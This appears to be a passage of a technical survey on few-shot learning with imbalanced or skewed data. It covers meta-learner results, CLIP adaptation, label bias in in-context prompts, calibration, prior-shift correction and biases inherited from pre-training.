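With 1 to 50 examples per class, learned step sizes account for 4.2 points of the gain over MAML and learned class weights for another 1.3. The learned weights beat division by class size by only 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues found that division helps the small classes but hurts the large ones too much. But division also lost 2 points when every class had ten examples and no balancing was needed, so its shorter training steps may partly explain why it does worse.

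The 2021 comparison included Bayesian TAML. After training on balanced tasks, its recall on the one-example class was 0.01, because those tasks had no uneven classes from which it could learn the weights. Training on uneven tasks raised this to 0.32. Augmented oversampling raised it to 0.38 while keeping the balanced training, and average recall across the five classes was 61%, compared with 59% after uneven training. The more elaborate method thus had no clear advantage over adding altered copies.

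### Training on uneven tasks

Meta-training on tasks with uneven class sizes should help a model that will later be used on such tasks. Ochal and colleagues tested this by drawing 1 to 9 examples per class in every training episode. ProtoMAML, in the table below, is a version of MAML whose last layer starts from ProtoNet's class averages.

| Learner | Balanced test, balanced training | Balanced test, uneven training | Uneven test, balanced training | Uneven test, uneven training |
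|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 64.37% | 51.65% | 55.54% | 49.24% |
| MAML | 61.83% | 50.79% | 50.83% | 43.14% |
| Matching Net | 62.27% | 59.58% | 57.26% | 54.79% |
| ProtoMAML | 65.87% | 62.22% | 55.66% | 57.36% |
| Relation Net | 64.76% | 63.50% | 58.86% | 61.33% |

Five of nine meta-learners did better on randomly uneven tasks after training on such tasks, but they usually did worse on balanced ones. ProtoNet and MAML did much worse on both. The larger classes may pull MAML's inner loop in a different direction in each episode, which would make a good common starting point harder to find. ProtoNet cannot use class size, so training on uneven tasks alone cannot teach it to correct for the imbalance.

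Training for five times as long narrowed the gaps but did not reverse them for ProtoNet or MAML. Oversampling during training helped both, yet their best scores on random tasks, 57.35% and 54.09%, were still below the 59.08% and 58.15% from balanced training followed by augmented oversampling in use. (Imbalance in the meta-training dataset as a whole is a separate matter and did much less harm.)

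### The same problem in larger pre-trained models

In the 2021 study, deeper backbones reduced the accuracy loss from imbalance only slightly. Averaged over methods and remedies, random imbalance lowered accuracy by 7.2 points with the four-layer backbone and by 6.0 with a ten-layer residual network. More recent studies of models that match images to text found similar results.

Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot, Now for Real*, adapted three such models to tissue samples, eye photographs and chest X-rays. They drew the support images in proportion to how common each condition was in the training data, at an average of four per class. In one version every condition had at least one image, and in another some could be missing. These are the average recalls over classes, from 20 random draws:

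| Method | Balanced | Uneven, all classes present | Uneven, classes may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text descriptions only | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Linear head | 59.0% | 55.3% | 54.4% |
| TIP-Adapter | 60.8% | 37.4% | 37.7% |
| TIP-Adapter, fine-tuned | 63.1% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| SS-Text+ | 63.0% | 61.1% | 60.2% |

TIP-Adapter stores the support features and adds up a query's similarity to all the examples of each class, so a condition with more examples gets a higher total. When the classes were imbalanced, using the descriptions alone would have worked better than adding the labelled images.

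SS-Text+, the method that Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues propose, relies more on the text when a class has few images. Combining two steps of their derivation gives the class vector

w_c = t_c + (K_c² / N) v̄_c

where t_c comes from the description, v̄_c is the average of the class's K_c image features and N is the number of support images. In the 25-image example, the single finch photograph has a weight of 0.04 against 1 for the text, while the catamaran average has a weight of 3.24. A class with no photographs keeps its text vector. The method then pushes the class vectors apart, which adds 0.7 points with an average of 16 images per class.

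Weighted losses did help here. With an average of 16 images per class and none missing, dividing by class size raised the linear head's average recall from 61.9% to about 64.0%. Adding LDAM, a loss that enforces wider margins for smaller classes, raised it to about 64.3%. Stronger pre-trained features may explain why weighting was more reliable than in the 2021 tests, but the tasks and the measure also differed.

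Baklouti, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *PRiSM*, tested CLIP on ten datasets of ordinary images, with 400 tasks in each setting. They drew class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which can make a few classes dominate. The table covers tasks with most of each dataset's classes:

| Method | Mild, 4 per class | Mild, 16 per class | Severe, 4 per class | Severe, 16 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
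| Tip-Adapter | 62.98% | 45.98% | 49.64% | 33.25% |
| CoOp (learned prompt) | 65.28% | 72.49% | 58.15% | 59.85% |
| LP++ (linear head) | 73.32% | 76.06% | 68.26% | 66.26% |
| LP++ with focal loss | 73.69% | 76.51% | 69.28% | 68.16% |
| ProLIP (adapted projection layer) | 76.43% | 79.19% | 72.62% | 72.48% |

Under severe imbalance, quadrupling the number of images did not improve most methods. With an average of 16 images per class, five of the nine versions tested scored below the 67.5% that CLIP reached from descriptions alone. Focal loss raised LP++'s score by 1 to 2 points.

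Part of this surprising result comes from how the researchers built the tasks. They guaranteed every class one image. These guaranteed images make up a quarter of the support set when classes average four images but only a sixteenth when they average 16, so the larger sets were also more uneven. Even in the milder setting, which the paper calls "near balanced", the standard deviation of the class proportions is about as large as their mean when there are many classes. The query sets were also uneven, with proportions drawn separately from those of the support sets, so these losses are not directly comparable with those from balanced queries.

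PRiSM is a correction that runs after another few-shot method. It adjusts the class vectors w_c to minimise

Σ_c ‖w_c − a_c‖² + β Σ_c ‖w_c − μ_c‖² − (λ / 2(C − 1)) Σ ‖w_c − w_c′‖²

The first term keeps each vector near the original method's vector a_c, the second pulls it towards the average μ_c of the class's image features, and the third pushes each pair of classes apart. C is the number of classes. The formula weights every class equally, however many images it has. PRiSM also makes small changes to the image encoder.

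With 16 images per class and severe imbalance, PRiSM raised LP++ from 66.26% to 72.29% and ProLIP from 72.48% to 74.10%. Applying PRiSM directly to CLIP's text descriptions gave the best result, 76.6%. Starting with any of the tested few-shot methods gave lower scores, probably because the imbalance had already affected their class vectors. As with SS-Text+, the descriptions seem to be the most useful protection, but they are available only for class names whose meaning the model has learned.

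### Majority-label bias in prompts

A language model that learns from labelled examples in its prompt tends to repeat the most frequent label. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this majority-label bias from biases towards recently seen examples and towards words common in pre-training.

Models that accept images have the same bias. *BiasICL* (2025) kept the number of examples constant and raised the share labeled positive. The models' rate of positive answers rose mostly linearly with that share, on both photographs of skin lesions and chest X-rays.

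The bias can be less regular. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, studied a language model that decides whether another model's answers are acceptable. They changed only the four examples in its prompt. On questions about one set of videos, human reviewers accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted 55 to 56% with two "yes" and two "no" examples, 58.0% with one "yes" and three "no", and 86.0% with three "yes" and one "no". The pattern was the same on a second dataset, where the model accepted 83.0% with three "yes" examples and human reviewers accepted 63.5%.

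Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leans towards "yes", so "no" examples must first cancel this tendency. But the tendency should then have appeared with balanced examples, where the model accepted about as many answers as people did. Only one prompt was skewed in each direction, and the one with three "yes" examples also had a different mix of question types. The errors (66 wrong acceptances and 7 wrong rejections among 200 answers) support the increase well, but the absence of an opposite effect needs more tests.

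### Calibrating the answers

The easiest correction is to choose the same number of examples for each label. If one label has too few examples, calibration can adjust the model's probabilities instead.

Contextual calibration, a method from 2021, replaces the query with text that has no content, such as "N/A". Any preference the model then shows must come from the prompt or from pre-training. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) averages over three such inputs to get the label probabilities W and corrects the score by

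corrected log-odds = log(p_pos / p_neg) − log(W_pos / W_neg)

Suppose the model gives "N/A" an 80% chance of being a positive review and a real review a 70% chance. The odds are 4 to 1 for "N/A" and 2.33 to 1 for the real review. Dividing the real review's odds by those for "N/A" gives 0.58 to 1, or a corrected probability of 37%, so the answer changes to negative. The method assumes that an unbiased model would give every label the same probability when the input has no content.

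Some systems choose different examples for every query, which makes calibration expensive because the bias has to be measured again each time. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, avoid the extra runs by using probabilities that the model calculates anyway as it reads the prompt. Just before it reaches the label yⱼ of example eⱼ, it has a prediction based on the earlier examples D. The surprise is

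−log p(yⱼ | eⱼ, D)

Tan and colleagues inserted new examples into fixed prompts and found that the more surprising an example's label was, the further it shifted the model's general preference towards that label. A prompt's effect therefore depends on more than the number of examples per label. Their method feeds the sequence of surprises into a small recurrent network, which calculates a correction for each label.

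Across eight language datasets, this raised average accuracy by 4.59 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.54 points for Qwen2.5-7B, two open language models. The tests did not vary the label counts separately, so the gains may come from correcting several biases at once. The recurrent network also needs labelled training queries, which someone with only a handful of examples would not have. Contextual calibration is more practical for that user, although it needs three extra model runs for each new prompt.

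## Skewed training sets and changed class frequencies in use

Uneven data can affect a few-shot learner even when the support set is balanced. If some classes in the meta-training set have far more images than others, accuracy on new classes usually falls by only a few points. If classes are more or less common in use than they were in training, a short formula can correct the model's probabilities, provided someone knows the new frequencies. New tasks that differ from most of the training tasks are a harder problem. Training on the hardest tasks helps but lowers accuracy on the kinds of task most common in training. Fine-tuning every weight of a large pre-trained model on skewed data can lower accuracy on rare classes by about 14 points while overall accuracy rises.

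### Skew in the meta-training set

In 2021, Ochal and colleagues made skewed versions of miniImageNet's 64 training classes, keeping the total at about 19,200 images. In one version, half of the classes had 30 images each and the other half had 570, an imbalance ratio of 19. Training on this set lowered the learners' accuracy on balanced 5-way 5-shot tests with new classes by an average of 3.1 points. Uneven class sizes within tasks lowered some learners' accuracy by up to 20 points, with an imbalance ratio of only 9.

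Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues (2021), in *How Sensitive Are Meta-Learners to Dataset Imbalance?*, see this as a strength of meta-learning. But in the same test, the meta-learners lost about 4.1 points on average, while the methods trained as ordinary classifiers (two fine-tuned baselines and SimpleShot, which compares queries with class averages) lost about 0.5.

The same pattern appeared on a larger set of 900 ImageNet classes with 20 to 1,300 images each, a ratio of 65. The balanced version had about the same total number of images:

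| Learner | Balanced training set | Long-tailed training set | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned head | 62.57% | 62.47% | −0.10 |
| SimpleShot | 63.36% | 62.20% | −1.16 |
| MAML | 62.83% | 58.69% | −4.14 |
| ProtoMAML | 65.44% | 60.97% | −4.47 |
| DKT | 64.77% | 59.76% | −5.01 |
| Matching Net | 64.51% | 59.39% | −5.12 |
| ProtoNet | 67.97% | 61.67% | −6.30 |

ProtoNet was the most accurate learner after balanced training, but the fine-tuned head was the most accurate after long-tailed training.

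Ochal and colleagues suspect that the cause is how episodes choose their images. An episode is equally likely to pick any class, so each image in a small class appears more often than each image in a large one, and the network may overfit the images it sees most. Each task needed 20 images per class (5 for support and 15 as queries). An episode that included a class with 20 images therefore used all of them, while in an episode that included a class of 1,300, each image of that class had a 1 in 65 chance of appearing. Ordinary training normally uses every image about equally often.

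Ordinary training did worse when a whole kind of image was rare. In another test, all 22 animal classes had 25 training images each, the other 42 classes had 444 each, and the new tasks used bird photographs. The baselines and SimpleShot scored an average of 4.0 points lower than when 22 randomly chosen classes were reduced instead, while the meta-learners scored only 0.6 points lower.

### Why new classes are partly shielded

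A skewed training set can harm an ordinary classifier in two ways. The head learns to favour common classes, and the backbone learns fewer of the features that identify rare ones. A few-shot learner fits a new head to each support set, so it does not keep the old head's bias. The shortage of rare-class features also matters less, because the backbone can learn features useful for a new class from many training classes. For example, a backbone that has seen few weasels can still learn to detect fur and ears from images of dogs, if dogs are common in the training set, and these features help identify a ferret.

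This would also explain why skew does more harm when all the animals are rare, since the model then has fewer examples of fur or feathers to learn from. Ochal and colleagues expect skew to harm performance more on the training classes than on new ones, but they did not test this. They also point out that real datasets can have imbalance ratios far above 100.

Dataset skew and uneven class sizes within tasks together lowered performance by 15 points on average, compared with 12 points when their separate losses are added up. Ochal and colleagues call this effect significant in one place and slight in another, and for MAML and SimpleShot, adding dataset skew to uneven tasks made no significant difference. A weaker backbone may place the classes closer together, so that noise in a prototype based on one image changes more predictions.

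### Correcting for changed class frequencies

Suppose a model learns to detect a disease from equal numbers of scans with and without it, and gives a new scan a 60% chance of showing the disease. In the clinic where doctors use the model, only 10% of scans show it. This difference in class frequencies is called prior shift, and Bayes' rule shows how to correct for it:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

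If diseased scans still look the same as they did in training, and so do healthy ones, p(x | y) has not changed. One can then divide each probability by the class's old frequency, multiply by the new one, and rescale the results to add up to 1:

p_use(y | x) = p_train(y | x) r(y) / Σⱼ p_train(j | x) r(j), with r(y) = p_use(y) / p_train(y)

The correction gives 0.6 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.12 for disease and 0.4 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.72 for no disease. The corrected probability of disease is therefore 0.12/(0.12 + 0.72), or about 14%. At these frequencies, disease is the more likely answer only if the model's uncorrected probability of disease is above 90%.

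Choosing the more likely answer minimises the total number of errors but misses more of the rare cases. A doctor who prefers false alarms to missed diseases can use the corrected probability and still order a second test when it is 14%.

The correction works only if the model's original probabilities are accurate and the new frequencies are known. A crop-mapping study from 2021 took the frequencies from agricultural statistics. Other methods estimate them from the model's predictions on unlabelled data. Suppose a model is known to flag 80% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones, and in the clinic it flags 17% of all scans. The share r of diseased scans then solves 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.17, which gives 10%. However, five labelled scans per class are too few to measure the 80% and 10% rates reliably.

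The correction can also be part of training. The logit-adjusted loss adds the logarithm of each class's training frequency p(y) to its score z:

L(x, y) = −log [ exp(z_y + log p(y)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + log p(j)) ]

The added terms account for the class sizes, so the scores only have to capture what distinguishes the classes. After training, the user drops the added terms, and the model behaves as if all classes were equally common.

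In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the adjusted loss when adapting CLIP. They used ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 training images each, and tested all classes equally. The adjusted loss raised accuracy on tail classes (fewer than 20 images) from 33.7% to 61.7%, but lowered accuracy on head classes (more than 100 images) from 84.7% to 79.7%.

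### DirPA: random class frequencies during training

Sometimes nobody knows the new frequencies in advance. Reuss, Gikalo and Körner (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a method called Dirichlet prior augmentation, or DirPA, which exposes the model to many possible frequencies during training. At each step, it draws a random set of class proportions π from a Dirichlet distribution and adjusts the scores:

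z′ = z + τ log π

This is the same adjustment as in the logit-adjusted loss, but with random class frequencies instead of the real ones. The setting τ controls the strength of the adjustment, and α controls how uneven the random frequencies are. The model makes no adjustment after training.

Suppose two crops have equal scores, τ is 1, and the draw gives them proportions of 0.9 and 0.1. The predicted probability of the second crop drops from 50% to 10%. If the field contains that crop, the loss rises from 0.69 to 2.30, and the network has to separate the two crops more widely to bring the loss back down. At the next step, a different crop may be at a disadvantage.

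Reuss, Gikalo and Körner (2026), in *DirPA*, extended the tests from Estonia to eight European countries. The model identifies the crop in a field from a year of satellite measurements. It pre-trained on fields in Austria and Germany, then fine-tuned on at most k labelled fields per crop in the target country. These are the results for Estonia with the usual cross-entropy loss:

| Fields per crop | Accuracy, without | Accuracy, with DirPA | Kappa, without | Kappa, with DirPA | Macro F1, without | Macro F1, with DirPA |
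|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8% | 43.6% | 0.200 | 0.306 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 35.0% | 52.9% | 0.275 | 0.401 | 0.094 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.334 | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.101 |
| 20 | 47.9% | 60.1% | 0.383 | 0.479 | 0.117 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 57.5% | 64.0% | 0.487 | 0.532 | 0.174 | 0.127 |

Kappa measures how far accuracy exceeds the level expected by chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect accuracy. Macro F1 combines precision and recall into a score for each crop and then averages the scores, so parsley counts as much as wheat.

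DirPA raised accuracy and kappa in every row but lowered macro F1 in four of the five, so the gains came mainly from common crops. Reuss and colleagues accept this as a necessary trade-off. The accuracy figures also look better than they are, because grassland made up 46% of the Estonian fields in the 2025 study. A classifier that always answered "grassland" would have a kappa of 0 but would be right more often than DirPA, which reached 43.6% accuracy with one field per crop.

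Many of the remaining errors came from confusing similar crops. When Reuss and colleagues grouped the crops into broad types of land cover, DirPA raised one-field accuracy in Estonia from 57.7% to 73.0%, and macro F1 rose too.

Results varied between countries. With five fields per crop, kappa rose from 0.198 to 0.314 in Slovenia and from 0.278 to 0.371 in Belgium, but only from 0.092 to 0.097 in Portugal. In Latvia it stayed at 0.243 with cross-entropy but rose from 0.244 to 0.345 with focal loss. Reuss and colleagues report that countries with more uneven crops benefit more. This fits the results for Belgium, Slovenia and Estonia better than those for Latvia.

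The source of the improvement is unclear. DirPA's random proportions do not favour any crop, and training data with one field per crop do not show that grassland is common. The validation data do show this, since they consist of about 5,000 labelled fields with roughly the natural mix of crops. Reuss and colleagues used these fields to choose the settings and the stopping point for all the methods, but DirPA had two extra settings to fit to them. Someone with only one labelled field per crop would not have such a validation set. With one, they could instead count the crops and apply the correction from Bayes' rule. Reuss and colleagues left out a comparison with this correction as beyond the scope of their study, so DirPA may be no better than the correction.

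### Training for the hardest tasks

Changed class frequencies are a fairly mild problem, because each class still looks the same. A learner may also face whole tasks of a kind that was rare in meta-training. Ordinary MAML minimises the average loss over training tasks, so it can do badly on rare kinds without much effect on its objective. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, minimise the largest loss instead:

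min over θ of max over i of Fᵢ(θ)

Fᵢ is the average query loss, after adaptation, on tasks of kind i. The largest Fᵢ is also the worst average loss that any mixture of these kinds could produce, so a low value protects the learner however common each kind becomes. In practice, the method gives every kind of task a weight and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a few kinds of task at random and draw one task of each.
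2. Adapt the model to each task and measure its query loss.
3. Update the shared parameters θ to reduce the weighted loss.
4. Raise the weight of each kind in proportion to its loss, then adjust all the weights so that they add up to 1.

Collins and colleagues tested this on Omniglot, treating each alphabet as a kind of task. Ordinary MAML drew its training tasks from all possible sets of characters within an alphabet, which strongly favours large alphabets. For example, an alphabet of 40 characters has about 12 times as many sets of five as an alphabet of 25, but 2.6 million times as many sets of 20. These are the 1-shot results:

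| Task and method | Training alphabets, weighted average | Training alphabets, worst | New alphabets, average | New alphabets, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way, MAML | 98.4% | 82.4% | 93.5% | 82.5% |
| 5-way, task-robust | 97.4% | 95.0% | 93.1% | 85.3% |
| 20-way, MAML | 99.2% | 33.9% | 67.6% | 49.7% |
| 20-way, task-robust | 92.2% | 82.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |

The weighted average, which counts each alphabet as often as it appeared in MAML's training, fell by 7 points on 20-way tasks. But average accuracy on new alphabets rose by 6.7 points, because MAML had specialised in a few large alphabets.

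Part of that gain may come from how the task-robust method sampled training alphabets, since it also picked them with equal probability. The comparison does not include ordinary MAML with the same equal sampling, so it is unclear how much the changing weights added.

A second experiment used equal sampling for both methods. The learner saw five points on a sine wave and had to predict the rest of the curve. Of the 100 kinds of training task, 95 had small waves and 5 had very tall ones, while the test covered every height in between. The task-robust method cut the worst squared error from 3.89 to 2.82 but raised the average error slightly, from 1.02 to 1.09. This is better evidence that the weights themselves help, though on a much simpler problem.

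Collins and colleagues also prove a bound for new kinds of task that are mixtures of the training kinds. The expected loss on these tasks is at most the worst training loss plus a term that accounts for the limited number of training tasks. The bound does not cover tasks outside those mixtures, such as classifying medical scans after training on alphabets.

Focusing on the single worst kind of task is risky because its weight will keep growing if the model can't learn it, for example when its labels are wrong. A softer objective could average the loss over the hardest tenth of the tasks. An earlier heuristic from 2019 instead penalises unequal losses within each batch of tasks.

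### Fine-tuning large models on long-tailed data

With a pre-trained model such as CLIP, the amount of fine-tuning can matter more than the skew in the data. Shi and colleagues compared several ways of adapting CLIP to ImageNet-LT. Every trained version used the adjusted loss, and its final layer started from CLIP's text descriptions of the classes:

| What the training changes | All classes | Head classes | Medium classes | Tail classes |
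|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.3% | 69.2% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| Final layer only | 74.4% | 77.6% | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| All weights | 74.4% | 82.2% | 73.9% | 53.8% |
| A small, arbitrary share of the weights | 77.8% | 80.9% | 76.9% | 72.2% |
| Small added modules (LIFT) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% |

Fine-tuning all weights left accuracy on tail classes 14 points lower than with no training. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this drop, because it is the same as when only the final layer is trained. On Places-LT, a dataset of scenes, full fine-tuning lowered tail accuracy from 45.9% to 36.2%. *LIFT+* (2025) also found that full fine-tuning helps head classes and severely harms tail classes.

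The correction for class frequencies assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use, and Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the failure of this assumption. When a tail class has only a few images, full fine-tuning changes the features so much that the training images no longer resemble new images of the same class. Adjusting for class sizes cannot fix this mismatch. Changing only a small share of the weights kept the features of training and new images similar while still separating the classes well. It made little difference which weights the training changed, so the benefit seems to come mostly from changing few of them.

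Shi and colleagues' method, LIFT, trains about 0.6 million parameters here, compared with almost 150 million in an earlier method that fine-tunes all of CLIP. But the small modules account for only part of its accuracy. Initializing the final layer from the text descriptions raised tail accuracy further, from 61.7% to 71.5%, and averaging predictions over altered copies of each image added another two points.

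### When updating the backbone is worthwhile

*Beyond Scarcity* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that data scarcity alone does not determine whether to train the backbone, although the results on CLIP might suggest leaving it unchanged whenever data are scarce. In standard long-tailed benchmarks, rare classes have fewer images, and those images also appear less often while the backbone is being trained. Zhang and colleagues separately varied the number of images and how often they appeared.

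The researchers first trained a small network on CIFAR-100, then corrected its final layer with balanced sampling. They then continued training two copies on the same images in the same order, one with only the final layer trainable and the other with the whole network trainable. The difference in the copies' accuracy on the rare classes shows how much updating the backbone adds. The researchers decided in advance that a gain of less than one point would not justify the extra computation.

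With five images in each of the rarest classes, the gain depended on how often the backbone had seen them:

| Dataset | Equal exposure for all classes | Long-tailed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.17 to 0.28 points | 1.61 to 1.94 points |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.24 to 0.38 points | 1.43 to 1.78 points |

The ranges cover three ways of continuing training. Both columns had the same available images, so scarcity cannot explain the difference. Giving tail classes fewer images while keeping exposure equal lowered their accuracy from 62.1% to 40.8%, but the gain from updating the backbone stayed below 0.3 points.

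The timing of the exposure also mattered. When the backbone had learned from equal exposure, switching to long-tailed sampling afterwards raised the gain only to 0.34 points. The gain was still 1.86 points when the backbone had learned from long-tailed exposure and sampling was balanced afterwards. Updating the backbone in that case also slightly improved accuracy on common classes, so the rare classes did not benefit at the expense of the common ones.

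These findings are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues, who fine-tuned a large pre-trained model directly on skewed data. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on the skewed data from the start and used balanced sampling for the later updates. Their result is most useful to someone who controls the whole training process and knows how often each class appeared in the backbone's training data. That frequency is usually unknown for rare classes in a downloaded model such as CLIP, so training only the final layer or a few added weights is safer.

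## Biases inherited from pre-training data

A model can keep relying on a misleading cue from its pre-training data even if the cue never appears in the new task's data. Fine-tuning every weight on well-chosen data can remove much of this reliance, but it often takes hundreds or thousands of images. Few-shot learners have far fewer, and many never update the pre-trained backbone.

### How a misleading cue survives

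*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) studies two kinds of bias. A spurious correlation links a class to something that often appears with it but does not define it. If most pre-training photographs of ferrets show them behind wire, the model may treat wire as evidence of a ferret. Underrepresentation means some forms of a class are rare or missing in the data. A model that has only seen soap in pump bottles may not recognise a bar of soap.

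Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why a spurious correlation can survive fine-tuning. For a training example x with label y (0 or 1), one gradient step changes the weights w by

−η (σ(w·x) − y) x

where η is the step size and σ turns a score into a probability. Each change is a multiple of x, so training cannot alter the weights in a direction that is absent from all the examples.

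Suppose a classifier uses two features, body shape and wire. Body shape is positive for ferrets and negative for meerkats, and wire is 1 if there is wire in the picture and 0 otherwise. Pre-training gave these features the weights 1 and 3, and a positive score means "ferret". Fine-tuning might raise the first weight to 4, but the second stays at 3 because the new photographs show no wire. A meerkat with a shape value of −0.5 then scores −2 without wire and is classified correctly. Behind wire it scores −2 + 3 = 1, so the model misclassifies it as a ferret, an error that testing only on photographs without wire would not reveal.

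With 25 photographs and 1,600 features, at least 1,575 independent directions stay unchanged from pre-training. A new head on a frozen backbone avoids this problem if the head's weights start at zero. But the backbone still responds to wire, which can disturb the features the head uses to tell the animals apart.

### Planted and natural cues after transfer

Salman and colleagues first pre-trained a model on a version of ImageNet in which some of the dog photographs had an added yellow square but kept their original labels. They then transferred the model to datasets without any squares and measured how often adding a square to a correctly classified test image made the model misclassify it. This happened more often than with a model pre-trained on unaltered images. The effect was strongest with a frozen backbone but remained after full fine-tuning. It appeared even when only a small share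 of the source images had the square, and it did not grow steadily with that share.

Adding squares equally across the classes in the new training data removed the bias under full fine-tuning but only reduced it with a frozen backbone. Most of these tests used ResNet-18. In a test on CIFAR-10, the planted cue affected other architectures less than ResNet-18 under full fine-tuning, but not with a frozen backbone.

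Models also stayed sensitive to more realistic cues after fine-tuning. In one experiment, the source photographs always showed dogs with people and cats without them. Fine-tuning on 485 dogs and 485 cats, with no people, left the model sensitive to people whether or not the backbone was frozen. In another, a model learned to tell young faces from old ones using 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women. Salman and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 10,000 faces, split equally among young women, young men, old women and old men. It still relied on gender more than a model whose source data was balanced.

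They also looked for biases that ImageNet models already have. A chain-link pattern makes such models more likely to predict "chainlink fence", and a yellow circle makes them more likely to predict "tennis ball". CIFAR-10 has neither class. When the researchers put these patterns on its test images, the predictions of models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch stayed almost evenly spread over the ten classes, while those of models transferred from ImageNet became heavily skewed with either kind of fine-tuning. The same happened with a hat, and with several other target datasets.

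Even a dataset as large as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, may not remove a model's reliance on a cue that the dataset lacks. However, pasting a fence pattern onto every picture is an artificial test and does not show how many errors real fences would cause.

### Correcting the bias with fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky reached a more hopeful conclusion by changing the fine-tuning data. They trained every layer of a ResNet-50 to recognise attributes in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. In the test data for one attribute, bags under the eyes, women made up 20% of the people who had it. The researchers raised this share in the training data, either by choosing different images or by giving the existing ones different weights. These are the results with 1,024 training images and a backbone pre-trained without labels:

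| Women's share in training | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

AUC is the chance that a face with the attribute scores higher than one without it. The gap is the false alarm rate for women minus the rate for men, so a gap of −0.46 means the model wrongly predicted eye bags far more often in men. Moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about 40% with no loss of AUC. Reweighting helped less but needs no new photographs.

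Not all of this gap came from pre-training, because the original fine-tuning data also linked eye bags to men. The experiment does not separate the two sources. In a second experiment that better isolates the effect of pre-training, Wang and Russakovsky pre-trained one model to classify gender and three control models to recognise other attributes, then fine-tuned all four on the same data. With 1,024 images, the gender model was more biased than every control on four of the 11 attributes and no more biased than the controls on the other seven.

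The inherited bias was stronger when the new data also linked the attribute to gender, and when gender was easier to see than the attribute. Adding images reduced the bias. For earrings, which are easy to see and less strongly linked to gender, the gender model and the control had similar gaps after about 512 images, compared with about 4,096 for eye bags. But extra data can also reinforce reliance on a cue. On a set of photographs chosen for their objects' strong link to gender, going from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the difference between the two backbones.

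Underrepresentation followed a similar pattern. Wang and Russakovsky combined pairs of CelebA attributes into single classes, such as blond and brown hair into "light hair", and pre-trained on only one attribute from each pair. After fine-tuning on 128 images with both attributes equally common, AUC on the attribute missing from pre-training was 0.124 lower than with a backbone pre-trained on that attribute. With 1,024 images, the difference was 0.036. Raising the missing attribute's share of the positive fine-tuning examples from 10% to 30% closed the difference in 6 of 12 pairs with 128 images and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

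Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. This explanation fits the yellow-square results but not the results on balanced faces, where the bias also survived full fine-tuning. In that experiment the source and target tasks were the same, so the model may have fitted the new data with only small changes to its weights.

### Why a handful of examples is the hard case

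A small support set often cannot show which features are irrelevant. With five ferret and five meerkat photographs, a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the animal and present half the time has a 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512, chance of separating the two groups perfectly. If a backbone had 1,600 independent features of this kind, about three would separate the groups by chance. With one photograph per class, about 800 would. If the model had inherited a preference for one of these features from pre-training, the support set would seem to justify it.

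Careful selection is also less precise with so few images. Replacing one of five photographs changes a cue's frequency by 20 percentage points, and someone with only five photographs of a rare species may have no replacement. Wang and Russakovsky needed larger changes to the data with 128 training images than with 1,024. ProtoNet and R2-D2 also keep the backbone fixed when they learn a new task, and Salman and colleagues could not fully remove the planted cue in that setting.

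*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that requires neither changing the backbone nor identifying the cue. A linear head with a penalty on large weights relies more on features that vary a lot, because a small weight on them is enough to change the score. For example, to have the same effect on the score, a background feature with a standard deviation of 5 needs only a fifth of the weight that a bird feature with a standard deviation of 1 needs, so its squared-weight penalty is 1/25 as large. Whitening rescales the features to equal variance and removes the correlations between them, which takes away this advantage.

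On Waterbirds, where most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, whitening raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 points. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on a language task, where the misleading cue may not be a high-variance feature. These tests used large training sets that contained the spurious correlation. Twenty-five photographs are too few to estimate how 1,600 features vary together, so a few-shot learner would probably also need unlabelled images.

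### Few-shot tests with misleading backgrounds

*MetaCoCo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 175,637 photographs in 100 classes and 155 contexts, such as "dog on grass". Support and query photographs can share a context or come from different ones, and learners did better when the contexts matched. With a 12-layer backbone, ProtoNet scored 42.69% on 1-shot tasks and 59.50% on 5-shot tasks, while R2-D2 scored 45.25% and 60.14%. The difference between matching and different contexts is better evidence that the learners relied on backgrounds than the low scores are, since those could also result from harder photographs.

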